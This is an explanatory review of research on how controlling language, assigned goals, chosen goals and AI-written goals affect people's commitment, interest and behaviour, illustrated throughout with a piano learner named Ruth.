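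Earlier results had been more encouraging. In 2014, Hooyman and colleagues taught people a modified cricket bowl in groups of 16, and those who heard supportive instructions bowled more accurately. However, only the supportive instructions compared the throw to a windmill, and St. Germain and colleagues suspect that this image improved people's aim, rather than the kinder wording. In a 2011 experiment by Reeve and Tseng, people attempted almost impossible puzzles. Those who heard controlling instructions felt the least autonomous, although all the groups did equally badly.

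The supportive recording also left out two of the five elements that St. Germain and colleagues say can make instructions supportive. It avoided controlling words, acknowledged negative feelings and appealed to people's own interests, but it didn't give meaningful reasons or offer choices. A meta-analysis by Su and Reeve (2011) had found an average effect of 0.63, more than twice as large, and many of its experiments used four or all five elements. Friendlier words may therefore do little unless a reason or a real choice comes with them. But because those experiments combined the elements, the average can't be used to tell how much the reasons contributed. Experiments on assigned goals address that question more directly.

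### Resistance is different from lost interest

Pressure can also provoke reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. According to reactance theory, when a message makes people feel they are losing the freedom to choose, that feeling produces anger and counterarguments. They may then ignore the message, or do the opposite to prove that they still can.

If the assistant told Ruth that she must practise on Tuesday, she might go to the cinema in protest and still love the piano as much as ever. An observer couldn't tell from the skipped practice alone whether the cause was reactance or lost interest. Reactance is directed at the order, so it should fade once the order is gone, while crowding out is a loss of interest in the activity. Reactance can even make an activity more attractive. If a neighbour forbade Ruth to play after eight, she might want to play more. To tell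 the two apart, researchers can ask people whether they feel angry or threatened, then measure their interest again once nobody is giving orders.

In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) compared the two-step account with its logical alternatives in an online experiment with 955 people, and the two-step account fitted the data better. But they studied reactance in people who were approached for advice, not in people who received it. When the request was only implied, these people felt a greater threat to their freedom if they thought the other person could have controlled the problem, and they then gave worse advice. The experiment supports the theory's account of how reactance works, but it doesn't show how Ruth would respond to advice. It also suggests that an indirect request can still feel like an imposition.

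Most evidence about how people react to controlling language comes from health campaigns. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard covering 35 studies and 10,658 people. Forceful messages, with phrases such as "must" and "have to", made people feel their freedom was threatened, and people who felt this way were angrier and silently argued more with the message. Gentler messages used words such as "could" and "consider".

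Reactance made people less willing to follow the advice, but the link was fairly weak and the results varied widely between studies. The number of forceful features in a message also did not predict how strongly people reacted. Deleting every "must" from an assistant's replies might therefore achieve less than a developer expects.

### Blunt, polite and hesitant chatbots

In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested reactance to a chatbot directly. They asked 158 Americans to imagine themselves in two situations each. For example, a participant might imagine that a doctor had diagnosed them with high blood pressure and they had decided to eat better, but tonight they wanted fast food. Other situations involved sleep, money, travel, saving water and voting. Participants told the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, what they intended to do, and it tried to change their minds in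 one of three styles.

The direct chatbot gave instructions such as "You should not buy a new larger television." The polite one made suggestions, sometimes after saying it respected the person's choice. The third used verbal leakage, meaning hesitations and slips that seemed to reveal disapproval by accident. For instance, it called a meal "a um, perhaps not the most health-conscious choice" before suggesting a salad.

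Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also described in their own words how the reply had affected their intentions, and one researcher sorted these answers without knowing which chatbot each person had used.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Felt threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
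| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers with no intention to change | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers with an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot provoked the least reactance and drew about three times as many answers expressing an intention to change as the direct one did. Verbal leakage was as irritating as direct instructions but more persuasive. One person who had used the direct chatbot admitted that its advice was correct but wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", which is pure reactance because it is unrelated to how much the person likes television.

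Anger scores were well under the midpoint of 4 even for the direct chatbot, so a blunt reply annoyed some people but didn't enrage the typical user. The exact size of the differences is also doubtful. Everyone was acting out a scenario, and nobody checked what they later ate or bought. The statistical tests also treated each person's two sets of answers as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

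Polite replies were also often longer and sometimes gave a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables could be healthier, while direct replies just stated what to do and what not to do. Some of the advantage of politeness may therefore come from giving reasons. The chatbot always contradicted a plan the person had just announced, whereas Ruth asked for a proposal, so a blunt answer would probably threaten her freedom less. But an assistant that kept pressing her to decide might threaten it more.

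However, people found the polite chatbot dull. They described it as "bland", "generic" and "monotone", and one said they would probably forget its reply. Cox and colleagues did not measure boredom with a questionnaire, so the evidence for this is limited to such comments and the low surprise scores. The polite chatbot was still the most persuasive in a single short conversation, and people rated all three styles about equally for making them stop and think. Dullness could matter more for a goal meant to last until June, because a forgettable proposal gives Ruth little help, even though it also puts little pressure on her.

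Cox and colleagues also discuss earlier studies in which politeness did not work best. Rea and colleagues found that an impolite robot made people feel more competitive and exercise harder, while some people thought a polite one was insincere. Carpenter and Pascual made a request directly and then added that the person was free to refuse. People found this less threatening than a plain direct request or a polite one, and more of them complied. For Ruth, the assistant could write, "Practise for 30 minutes on four evenings a week, but you are free to do something else entirely."

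## Goals set by managers, researchers and step-counting apps

Managers who assign a target rarely tell employees that they are free to do something else. Assigned targets still usually raise output, which is the best evidence that a supplied goal can work. Most of this evidence comes from research on goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed from the late 1960s.

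### Why hard, specific goals raise output

Latham (2001) recalls managers asking how to motivate pulpwood workers, who cut timber for paper mills and many of whom had not finished high school. Latham found an answer in Locke's doctoral research. Locke had given people arithmetic problems, anagrams and construction toys, and those with a specific, high goal did significantly better than those he only urged to do their best. In Latham's own survey data from the timber industry, goal setting was also associated with more wood cut per worker per hour.

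The best-known field example also comes from logging. In 1975, Latham and James Baldes reported on drivers who had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. The company assigned them a target of 94% and offered only praise for reaching it. Within nine months their loads had risen above 90% of the limit. The study had no comparison group, but loads had long been low and rose soon after the company set the target.

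According to the theory, people perform better with harder goals, as long as they can reach them and are committed to them. A specific, hard goal also works better than "do your best", because almost any result can pass for someone's best. Similarly, if Ruth resolved to play more piano this year, one extra evening would be enough to meet her goal.

Close to 400 studies have replicated the finding that hard goals improve performance more than easy ones, according to the book *Work Motivation*, on tasks that range from pressing a button quickly to engineering. *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) pooled research from 1966 to 1984 and found strong support for goal-setting theory. Across several meta-analyses, hard goals improved performance over easy ones by a *d* of 0.52 to 0.82, and specific, hard goals improved it over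 vague ones by 0.42 to 0.80. These effects are medium to large, and they rest on far more evidence than any result about AI and motivation.

Locke and Latham explain the effect in four ways. A goal directs attention to what is relevant, increases effort, makes people persist, and prompts them to look for better methods. If Ruth has to play three complete pieces for her friends, she will probably spend less time on the openings she already knows and more on the awkward middle sections. The effect is stronger when people get feedback on their progress and weaker when the task is complex, because extra effort helps little until a person has found a good way to do the task.

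In goal-setting theory, an assigned goal works largely by changing the goal people set for themselves. Suppose an employee privately aims to finish 40 orders a day and a manager asks for 50. The employee may not accept 50 but may start aiming for 47, partly because the manager apparently thinks 50 is possible. This resembles internalisation, but self-determination theory is mainly about why people take up a goal, while goal-setting theory is mainly about how committed they are to it.

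### Orders, reasons and joint decisions

If commitment matters so much, people should do better with goals they helped to set. In the 1980s the psychologist Miriam Erez had evidence that they did, and Latham had evidence that helping to set them made no real difference. *It Was Science at Its Best*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, describes how Erez and Latham settled the matter. They reviewed each other's studies, then designed a series of experiments together, with Locke as mediator. All three published the results in 1988.

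The review found several differences in procedure, and the most important was how the experimenters assigned goals. Erez's experimenters assigned them curtly, in a style the three researchers called "tell". Latham's explained why the goal was worth reaching, which the researchers called "tell and sell". In both laboratories, other participants agreed on a goal with the experimenter or in a group. For Ruth, the curt version would be "Practise on four evenings a week." The second version would add that she forgets pieces when she leaves long gaps between sessions. In the third, she and the assistant would agree on the number of evenings.

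When the researchers compared these styles directly, people given a curt order were less committed and performed worse than people who had helped to decide. People given an order with a reason did about as well as those who had helped to decide. Erez and Latham had therefore both been right about their own data, because Erez had compared joint decisions with curt orders and Latham had compared them with explained ones.

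A fair comparison of assigned goals and jointly set goals has to keep their difficulty equal, because people who help to set a goal may agree to a harder one, and a harder goal raises performance by itself. With difficulty held constant, the experiments are good evidence that people can commit to a goal they had no say in. Consultation may still help, because people often know things that a manager doesn't. In 1994, Latham and colleagues traced the benefits of participation to the better strategies that people worked out together, rather than to stronger motivation.

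The experiments on wording did not show how much reasons and choices each contribute. In the 1988 experiments, giving a reason made most of the difference, and offering a choice added little. Those experiments did not fully separate the effect of a reason from that of tone, since someone who explains a goal is likely to sound warmer and more encouraging than someone who gives it curtly. Still, an AI assistant could easily give a reason, for example by telling Ruth in one honest sentence why it proposed four evenings.

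However, Latham, Erez and Locke were studying commitment and performance, not interest.

### Choosing a step target

*Effect of Goal-Setting Approaches Within a Gamification Intervention to Increase Physical Activity* (Patel, Bachireddy and colleagues, 2021) compared chosen and assigned goals in daily life. The researchers recruited 500 adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in and around Philadelphia, all of whom had cardiovascular disease or a raised risk of it. Everyone wore a step counter, and the researchers recorded each person's normal step count before randomly dividing them into five groups.

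The control group had no goal and only received a daily message with the previous day's step count. The other four groups also played a game, described in Physician's Weekly. Players began each week with 70 points and lost 10 for every day they missed their step goal. If they met the goal on at least four days, and so kept at least 40 points, they moved up a level, for example from silver to gold. Otherwise they moved down.

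According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Evaluation of the Novel Use of Gamification With Alternative Goal-setting Experiences (ENGAGE)*, participants in two of the four groups chose a target between 1,000 and 3,000 steps above their normal level, while those in the other two were assigned a target of 2,000 above it. Within each pair, one group had to reach the full target from the first day, and the other built up to it in equal weekly stages over eight weeks. Someone building up to 2,000 extra steps would start with 250 and add 250 each week.

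The main results come from weeks 9 to 16, when all four groups were working towards their full targets. The table gives each group's daily gain over the control group. The approximate figures are from *Choosing personal exercise goals then tackling them immediately is key*, Penn Medicine's announcement of the trial.

| | Full target at once | Gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their target | 1,384 steps | About 500 to 600 steps |
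| Received a target | About 500 to 600 steps | About 500 to 600 steps |

Only the group that chose a target and started at once showed a clear gain, about 23% of its normal level (95% confidence interval 805 to 1,963 steps). Patel and colleagues compared each group with the control group, but the comparison that matters for Ruth is between chosen and assigned targets. Among people who started at once, those who chose their target were ahead of those who were assigned one by roughly 830 steps a day. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error on that difference is about 580 steps either way, so the difference is probably real. It may be somewhat too large, though, because the best result among four groups is usually partly due to luck.

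Choosing their own goal made no difference for participants who built up to it gradually. If choosing a goal makes it feel like one's own, they should have benefited too. Patel and colleagues suggest that a target that changed every week discouraged people. Another possible reason is that these participants chose only their final goal, while the programme set the weekly targets. The trial supports starting at the full goal immediately and choosing the goal equally, because each made a difference only when combined with the other.

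The trial also does not show whether the choosers benefited from choosing or from the targets they chose. In the word-maze experiments, Abrahams gave the assigned groups the same targets that the choosers had picked, but Patel and colleagues did not. Their choosers could pick targets that suited them, such as 1,200 extra steps if they knew that was realistic or 3,000 if they were ambitious. A better fit would help even if choosing itself had no psychological effect.

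For the last eight weeks, the researchers turned off the game, and all five groups received only the daily message. The successful group stayed 1,391 steps ahead of the control group. This resembles the free-choice test, because people kept walking after the points had gone. If the game had crowded out motivation, step counts would have fallen below the control group's, and Patel and colleagues reported no such fall in any group. But participants were still wearing the device and seeing their daily count, and the researchers paid them for completing the trial. They may also have formed a habit, which can keep someone walking whether or not they enjoy it.

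Patel and colleagues suggest that choosing a goal gave people more intrinsic motivation to achieve it. Kevin Volpp, one of the researchers, similarly told Penn Medicine that people feel a goal they choose is theirs. Both are possible explanations for the step counts, but the trial measured neither. They also concern ownership and commitment more than enjoyment of walking.

Later trials have used the idea without testing it again. DAIC (2024), a cardiology magazine, describes one in which every participant chose their own increase, from options such as 33%, 40% or 50%. Alexander Fanaroff, one of the researchers, said that people are more likely to achieve goals they choose. I.M. Matters' *Gamifying exercise boosted physical activity among patients with peripheral artery disease* (2025) describes another trial with the same three percentages, in which daily steps rose by nearly 2,000. Everyone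 with a goal had chosen it, so neither trial could measure how much the choice contributed.

### When an algorithm sets the target

Users of step-counting apps can often choose between setting their own goal and letting the software set it. Earlier randomised trials found that goals based on a person's recent steps worked better than a fixed goal such as 10,000 a day, but most of them had fewer than 50 people in each group. In *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity*, Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group of existing users of SamenGezond, a Dutch health app.

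Every user of the app starts with a goal of 2,000 steps a day on five days a week. In February 2023 the company emailed 3,800 randomly selected users to ask whether this goal suited them. Of the 1,399 who replied, 933 kept the goal, 230 set a new one themselves, and 236 asked the app to set one. The app's algorithm sorted a user's daily step totals from the previous four weeks and set the goal at the total just below the middle, but never below 2,000 or above 8,000 steps.

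The original goal was trivial for most of these people. Those who changed it were already walking about 48,500 steps a week, or nearly 7,000 a day, so the study compares both kinds of new goal with something close to no goal.

Over the next four weeks, users with self-set goals gained 3,793 steps a week (about 8%) and users with algorithm-set goals gained 4,315 (about 9%). The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.72). Liu and colleagues calculated both gains against similar users who had ignored the email or never received it, although according to the paper's abstract the comparison was with users who kept the old goal. Users who answered the email and kept the old goal also gained 1,759 steps a week by that measure. Users who set their own goal gained about 2,030 more than that (*p* = 0.09), and users with an algorithm-set goal gained about 2,560 more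 (*p* = 0.02).

Because people had chosen their own route, the researchers paired each person with someone of about the same age, sex, recent activity and time on the app, and then compared the changes in their steps. If one person went from 48,000 to 54,000 steps a week while their match went from 48,000 to 50,000, the estimated effect would be 4,000 steps a week.

Matching can't remove every difference. A person who calls their goal too low may already be planning to walk more, so the plan, rather than the new goal, could explain the extra steps. The matching could also have exaggerated the gains. The researchers drew the matches from a pool that averaged only 13,000 to 15,000 steps a week, so they had to pick unusually active members. Some of those people had probably just had two exceptionally active weeks, and as they went back to normal, the people they were matched with would have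 appeared to improve. That might account for part of the gain among people who had changed nothing, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the email acting as a reminder.

The headline finding is that different people need different routes. The table below shows the weekly gains by how active people had been before.

| Earlier activity | Gain with a self-set goal | Gain with an algorithm-set goal |
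|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 384 steps | 5,094 steps |
| Middle half | 5,842 steps | 5,278 steps |
| Highest quarter | 4,266 steps | 1,446 steps |

The least active users gained only with the algorithm, and the most active seem to have gained only with their own goals. The evidence for the second result is weak, because the most active users' gain with their own goals was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). Calculated from the published margins of error, a gap between the two routes as large as the one for the most active users would appear about two times in five even if the routes worked equally well. For the least active users, the equivalent figure is about one time in twenty. Each of these four groups contained fewer than 70 people.

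If the pattern is real, how high the goals were may explain it better than who set them. The least active users set themselves an average goal of 3,730 steps a day, while the algorithm gave similar users 2,844. Liu and colleagues think, plausibly, these users overestimated what they could do.

They also argue that the algorithm's goals for the most active users, 7,061 steps on average, were too challenging. This is harder to believe because the algorithm based each goal on what the person had already done. With 28 days of data, it picked the 13th lowest daily step count, which the person had reached on at least 16 of those days, or about four days a week. Reaching it on five days a week is not much harder. The most active users who set their own goals chose an even easier 5,700 steps, so according to goal-setting theory they should have gained less, not more.

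Liu and colleagues explain some of their results by autonomy, but they did not measure motivation and had no data after the fourth week. Everyone with an algorithm-set goal had asked for one, so that group excludes people who would have resented it. This makes the study more relevant to Ruth, who asked for a proposal, than to someone whose assistant proposes goals uninvited. The resemblance is limited because the algorithm adjusted a number for people who had already decided to count their steps, whereas Ruth's assistant chose the piano as well as the number of evenings.

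### The order of the options

When people choose a goal from a menu, whoever wrote the menu still makes part of the decision. In *Goal Setting and Anchoring Effects on Meditation Using a Digital Platform*, Bowen and Beam (2026) tested how much the order of the options matters, using 18,559 Spotify users who had recently listened to a particular meditation teacher. One randomly selected group saw a pop-up asking on how many of the next seven days they intended to listen. The options started with "0 days" at the top and went up to "4 days or more", followed by "Prefer not to say". A second group saw the same question with "4 days or more" at the top and "0 days" fourth. A third group rated how much they liked the teacher and set no goal.

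When the most ambitious option came first, 37.4% of those who answered chose "Prefer not to say", compared with 25.3% when it came fourth. The order also changed which goals the rest chose. Among people who picked a goal, those who saw the most ambitious option first then listened on slightly more days, an average of 1.30 compared with 1.15.

Bowen and Beam suggest that the order may have influenced how much people meditated. A simpler explanation is that the ambitious first option put off the less enthusiastic users, and those who remained would have listened more anyway. The difference between the two lists disappeared once the researchers included the people who had chosen "Prefer not to say" (*p* = 0.50).

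The pop-up also had very little effect overall. Among everyone who saw a message, people asked for a goal listened on 0.96 days on average, and people asked for a rating listened on 0.94. Among those who answered, people who set a goal, which could be "0 days", listened on about 0.08 more days than those who gave a rating, or one extra day for every 12 people. This comparison is less reliable than the first because people chose whether to answer.

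This effect is much smaller than goal-setting theory might suggest, but a single tap on a pop-up probably creates little commitment. The result about order matters more for AI assistants. If Ruth's assistant offered her six, four or two evenings of practice, she might choose four and feel that the goal was her own. But after seeing six first, she might instead decide that goals were not for her and close the window. Patel's participants had the same kind of limited freedom, since they could choose any target between 1,000 and 3,000 extra steps.

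### When output rises and interest falls

Step counts and truckloads measure what people do, and may not reflect how much they enjoy it. According to goal-setting theory, people judge their results against their goals. If Ruth aims for three pieces and learns two, she may be less satisfied than if she had aimed for one and learned it, even though she learned twice as much. In studies of goal setting, the people with the hardest goals often achieve the most and are the least satisfied with any given result.

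In a 1980 laboratory experiment, Kevin Mossholder directly tested how assigned goals affect interest. According to San Diego State University's *External Pressures on Goal-Setting*, giving people specific, difficult goals reduced their later interest, persistence and satisfaction on an interesting task, but increased their interest while they worked on a boring one. The difference between interesting and dull activities also matters in research on rewards. Of the research on assigned goals, this experiment comes closest to showing crowding out in the strict sense.

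The loss of interest seemed to be greatest among people who failed to reach the goal. Much of it may therefore have come from failing rather than from being assigned a goal, in which case a hard goal that Ruth set for herself could put her off the piano just as easily. In goal-setting theory, harder goals produce better performance, but people also miss them more often. An assistant that proposed the most productive goal for Ruth might therefore be choosing the one most likely to make her lose interest.

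Cornell, in *A Potential Explanation for Negative Effects of Goal Setting on Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a different cause for the loss of interest. Experiments on goals often add other pressures, such as comparison with peers or the expectation that the experimenter will judge the result. Cornell predicted that people would stay more interested if their goal was only to complete something, without either pressure. If that is right, the weekly levels in Patel's game and the weekly check-ins of an AI assistant could affect motivation more than the goal itself.

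*Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, written by critics of goal setting, compares the practice to a strong medicine with real benefits and predictable side effects. Losing interest matters more in some activities than in others. A heart patient who walks an extra 1,400 steps a day benefits even if the walking is tedious. But if Ruth logged more piano practice while enjoying it less, an app that tracked only her practice would record this as progress.

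## When an AI picks or writes the goal

Some software decides more for the user than the Dutch step-counting app did. Earlier systems chose which of a person's goals they should pursue, and later ones wrote the goals.

### Software that ranked people's own goals

In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a web application that told people which of their goals to work on first. Users began with the most important thing they wanted to get done in their lives, which the application valued at 100%. They then added other goals and estimated how much each was worth compared with the first. They also divided their goals into milestones and estimated how many hours each milestone would take. The application gave every milestone points, ranked the milestones by points per hour, and recommended the goal that contained the top-ranked milestone.

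Ranking goals by points per hour favours quick jobs. Leaving milestones aside, suppose Ruth values giving a piano recital at 100 points and expects it to take 500 hours, which is 0.2 points per hour. She values having the piano tuned at 5 points and expects to spend an hour on it, so tuning ranks higher, at 5 points per hour. The recital would have to be worth 2,500 points to match that, but the scale stopped at 100.

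The researchers randomly divided 259 people into three groups. One group used the application and received its recommendation. Another used a placebo version, which recommended one of the user's goals at random. The third group named their most important goal for the coming week without using the application. People then rated how motivated they were to pursue the goal. The median rating was 6.3 out of 10 for the application's recommendation, 6 for the random recommendation and 8 for the goal people had chosen themselves.

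Comparison with the random group shows that the software's calculations did not increase motivation. People were about equally satisfied with calculated and random suggestions (0.61 and 0.57 on a scale from −3 to 3), but they found the calculated ones less useful and less interesting. Lieder and colleagues had wanted to steer people towards important long-term goals, but concluded that the software had mostly picked small ones that people could finish soon.

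It is harder to say why both groups with suggestions were less motivated than people who chose for themselves. Lieder and colleagues cite self-determination theory, but people choosing for themselves may simply have picked the goal that already motivated them most. Users of the application had to enter at least five goals, and a random pick from five will usually miss the favourite. If someone's motivation for their five goals is 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, a random pick will average 6 and their own pick will be 8, even if receiving a suggestion has no psychological effect.

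The groups differed in other ways too. People using the application answered questions about their life goals and plans for the next month, while people without it were thinking about the next week. Those who chose their own goals intended to spend a median of eight hours on them, compared with two hours for goals the software chose. Some of them had probably named a job or course that would have filled those hours anyway, and the software gave priority to goals that needed little time. The self-chosen goals also had a higher median self-concordance score, 4 compared with 2. Again, this could be due to either the act of choosing or the goal chosen.

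A fairer comparison would have included another group that entered five goals in the application and then picked one. Lieder and colleagues suggest improving the software in a similar way, by asking users whether they accept the top suggestion or prefer a different one.

### Losing the choice of what, when or how

Everyone who used Lieder's application had written their own goals, and the software recommended which one to pursue. Users could still decide when and how to pursue it. Researchers at Utrecht University have tried to measure how much choosing what to do matters compared with choosing when and how to do it.

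In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where a person or an AI could take any of the three decisions, the effect of losing one decision on agency mostly didn't depend on who made the others, so the losses added up. In *The impact of restricting ‘what’, ‘when’ and ‘how’ decisions on experienced agency*, Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with institutions, such as an employer or a government, in place of the person or AI. They recruited 150 people for one study and 97 students for another, and asked them to imagine everyday situations such as planning a holiday or improving their health. For each situation, participants saw all eight combinations of who decided what, when and how, and rated their freedom, control and responsibility from 1 to 7. The table shows the average fall in ratings when the institution took each decision.

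| Decision the institution took | Fall in agency, first study | Fall in agency, second study |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| How to do it | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| When to do it | 1.37 | 1.20 |

Losing the choice of what goal to pursue caused the largest single drop, but the drops from losing the choices of how and when to pursue it add up to more. In the first study, those two total 2.98 points, about one and a half times the figure for what. If that carries over to AI assistants, Ruth might feel freer with an assistant that suggested the piano and left the rest to her than with one that accepted her choice of the piano and then planned every session. Most advice about protecting autonomy concerns the choice of goal, so the combined effect of the other two choices is easy to overlook.

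In the second study, the researchers also told some students that they would be completely free to enjoy the result once they reached the goal. This promise did not make up for the decisions they had lost. If an assistant promised Ruth she could play whatever she liked after June, the plan would probably not feel any freer in February.

These effects are large partly because participants read that an institution would decide what they did and then rated their freedom of choice. They could answer correctly without feeling anything. No participant carried out a plan, and an institution's rule is much harder to ignore than an assistant's suggestion. The ranking of the three decisions is more informative than the size of the drops in ratings, because participants answered the same questions about each decision.

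### Three goals for the new year

Chi and colleagues ran the most direct test of goals written by an AI. In early 2026 they recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time and energy had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups.

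People in one group read a paragraph about the SMART criteria and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The web page blocked pasting to stop them from getting help from an AI. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used each person's reflection to write three SMART goals of the same length in the first person. These participants then retyped the goals word for word while the page checked their typing. The retyping was meant to equalize physical effort, so that any difference between the groups would come from composing the goals.

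In this group, Ruth would have typed out "I will practise the piano for 30 minutes on four evenings a week" although she hadn't asked for a goal, and she could not have changed four evenings to two.

Another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave each goal one point for every SMART criterion it met. The AI's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5 and people's own goals 3.70, a difference of about one criterion. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.2 to meet exactly these criteria, so its higher score mainly shows that it followed the instructions. The standardized difference was large (*d* = 2.26) because the scores for the AI's goals varied so little, with a standard deviation of only 0.14.

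Participants rated their goals right after typing them. Confidence here means how capable they felt of achieving the goal within its time frame, which psychologists call goal self-efficacy.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Wrote their own goals | Received goals from the AI | Size of difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
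| Confidence | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | No clear difference |

Chi and colleagues preregistered most of these predictions, but they were wrong about confidence. They expected people to feel at least as confident about the AI's goals, because well-structured goals should look more attainable. People found the AI's goals easier but felt less capable of achieving them, perhaps because the AI had set deadlines without seeing their schedules. They may also have doubted that they would make the effort.

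The clarity ratings are a useful check on the SMART scores. GPT-5.2's goals had more numbers and dates, but people understood their self-written goals about as well. Someone who writes "get back to the piano properly" may know what they mean by "properly", but a judge who sees only the text would mark the goal down as vague.

### Two weeks later

After two weeks, 332 of the 470 people returned, in similar proportions from each group. Before showing them their goals again, the researchers asked what they remembered. People who had written their own goals better remembered both the subjects and the details. This matters because people can't do much to pursue a goal they have forgotten, even if they feel it is their own. Composing the goals probably caused the difference, since the AI's goals contained more figures and deadlines that could have served as reminders.

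Of the people who wrote their own three goals, 72.8% reported acting on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those given goals by the AI. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 26-point difference is about 10 points either way.

The difference looks smaller goal by goal than it does when counting only people who acted on at least two goals. On average, people took at least one step towards 65% of the goals they had written themselves (1.95 of three) and 48% of the goals an AI had written for them (1.43 of three). That 17-point difference is still substantial, but people acted on nearly half of the AI-written goals. Without a comparison group that had no goals, it is unclear how many of those steps they would have taken anyway.

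The average ownership rating for the AI's goals changed little over two weeks, from 4.19 to 4.23, so there was no sign that people were coming to regard those goals as their own. The rating for self-authored goals fell from 6.22 to 5.84. Chi and colleagues conclude that people mostly did not internalise the goals within two weeks. This is a fair reading, although two weeks is a short time to get used to any goal, and many participants had barely begun.

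Commitment fell by 0.41 points among people who had written their own goals and by only 0.05 among those who had copied out the AI's. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to a floor effect, in which commitment to the AI's goals was already too low to drop much further. But that commitment, at 4.53, was above the midpoint of a scale that goes down to 1, so it had plenty of room to fall. More likely, some of the enthusiasm people feel just after writing a resolution wears off, and people who had only copied one out had less of it to begin with.

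### Whether ownership explains the difference

According to Chi and colleagues, people were less committed to the AI's goals because they felt less ownership of them. They support this with mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. For commitment, their figures imply roughly the following calculation:

- Receiving goals from the AI lowered ownership by 2.03 points.
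- Among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with about 0.64 points more commitment.
- The part of the effect that passes through ownership is therefore 2.03 × 0.64, or about 1.3 points. The whole difference in commitment was 1.52 points, so ownership accounts for about 85% of it.

Ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the difference, depending on the rating. SMART quality accounted for 83.5% of the difference in how hard the goals seemed, but none of the difference in commitment, importance or confidence. The two shares for difficulty add up to well over 100% because the researchers tested each explanation separately, so they are not parts of one total.

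A more basic problem with the calculation is that the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, but not ownership. They can therefore be confident that who wrote the goals caused the differences between the groups. But the 0.64 figure is a correlation between two sets of answers, and it could arise even if ownership had no effect on commitment.

Suppose GPT-5.2 proposes a running goal to two people, one who has meant to take up running for years and one who hates it. The first is likely to say that the goal feels like their own and that they are committed to it, and the second is likely to deny both. Ownership and commitment would then be correlated because both depend on how well the goal fits the person. If an assistant made the second person feel more ownership, for example by having them choose a title for the plan, that person might be no keener to run.

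People also answered all these questions in one sitting, and the questions overlap. Someone who agrees that they feel a strong personal connection to their goals will probably also agree that the goals reflect what they want. Commitment could equally produce ownership, since people may come to see a goal as theirs after deciding to pursue it. Swapping ownership and commitment in the calculation would probably give a high percentage too.

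Chi and colleagues answer this better for action. They measured ownership before anyone could act on the goals, so the later action cannot have caused the earlier feeling, and they describe the direction of cause as unambiguous. But this timing doesn't rule out a common cause such as fit. Someone who already wanted to run would both feel the goal was their own on the first day and go running over the next two weeks.

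The result for action is also weaker. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect, so about two thirds came through other routes, perhaps including memory. The estimated effect through ownership was 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.81, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

The analysis is also a weak test of whether goals that better meet the SMART criteria are more motivating. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's goals scored close to full marks, which left few poorly formed ones for comparison.

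A stronger test would vary people's sense of ownership while keeping the goals the same. Researchers could give everyone AI-written goals and ask a random half to explain, in their own words, why each goal might matter to them. If that half then felt more ownership and also did more, this would be much better evidence that ownership leads people to do more.

### People who doubt their own abilities

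Before writing anything, participants completed a questionnaire on trait self-efficacy, their general confidence that they can succeed at what they attempt. People one standard deviation below the average lost roughly 2.5 points of ownership on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 points for people one standard deviation above it. The loss was about 55% larger for the less confident group.

Chi and colleagues see a paradox here, because people who doubt themselves are the most likely to ask an AI for help. This is plausible, but they infer it from general research on self-efficacy and did not study who asks assistants for goals. People who seek a proposal may also respond to it differently from people who are given one in an experiment. An unconfident person who is relieved to have a plan might feel more ownership of it than these results predict.

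The evidence for the difference is moderate overall. It is strong for ownership (*p* < 0.001) and weaker for commitment (*p* = 0.03), and the difference did not appear in people's confidence about the particular goals (*p* = 0.53). Accounting for self-efficacy in this way explained only an extra 1.5% of the variation in ownership. More confident people also lost a great deal of ownership, so an assistant that wrote goals only for them would not avoid the problem.

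If the pattern is real, it is a reason not to do more of the work for a hesitant user, although that is the natural response. Chi and colleagues recommend helping such users put their own goals into words, but their experiment did not test this. Leaving the wording to the user also does not guarantee commitment. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach and found higher commitment in the control group.

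### Goals that nobody could edit or refuse

People in the AI group could not reword a goal, ask for a different one or turn all three down. They had to copy the goals out word for word, and Chi and colleagues accept that this may have made the goals feel more distant. The researchers defend the copying as a way to isolate the effect of authorship, and say that it tests only one of many possible designs. Ruth, by contrast, can change her goal or ask for a different one.

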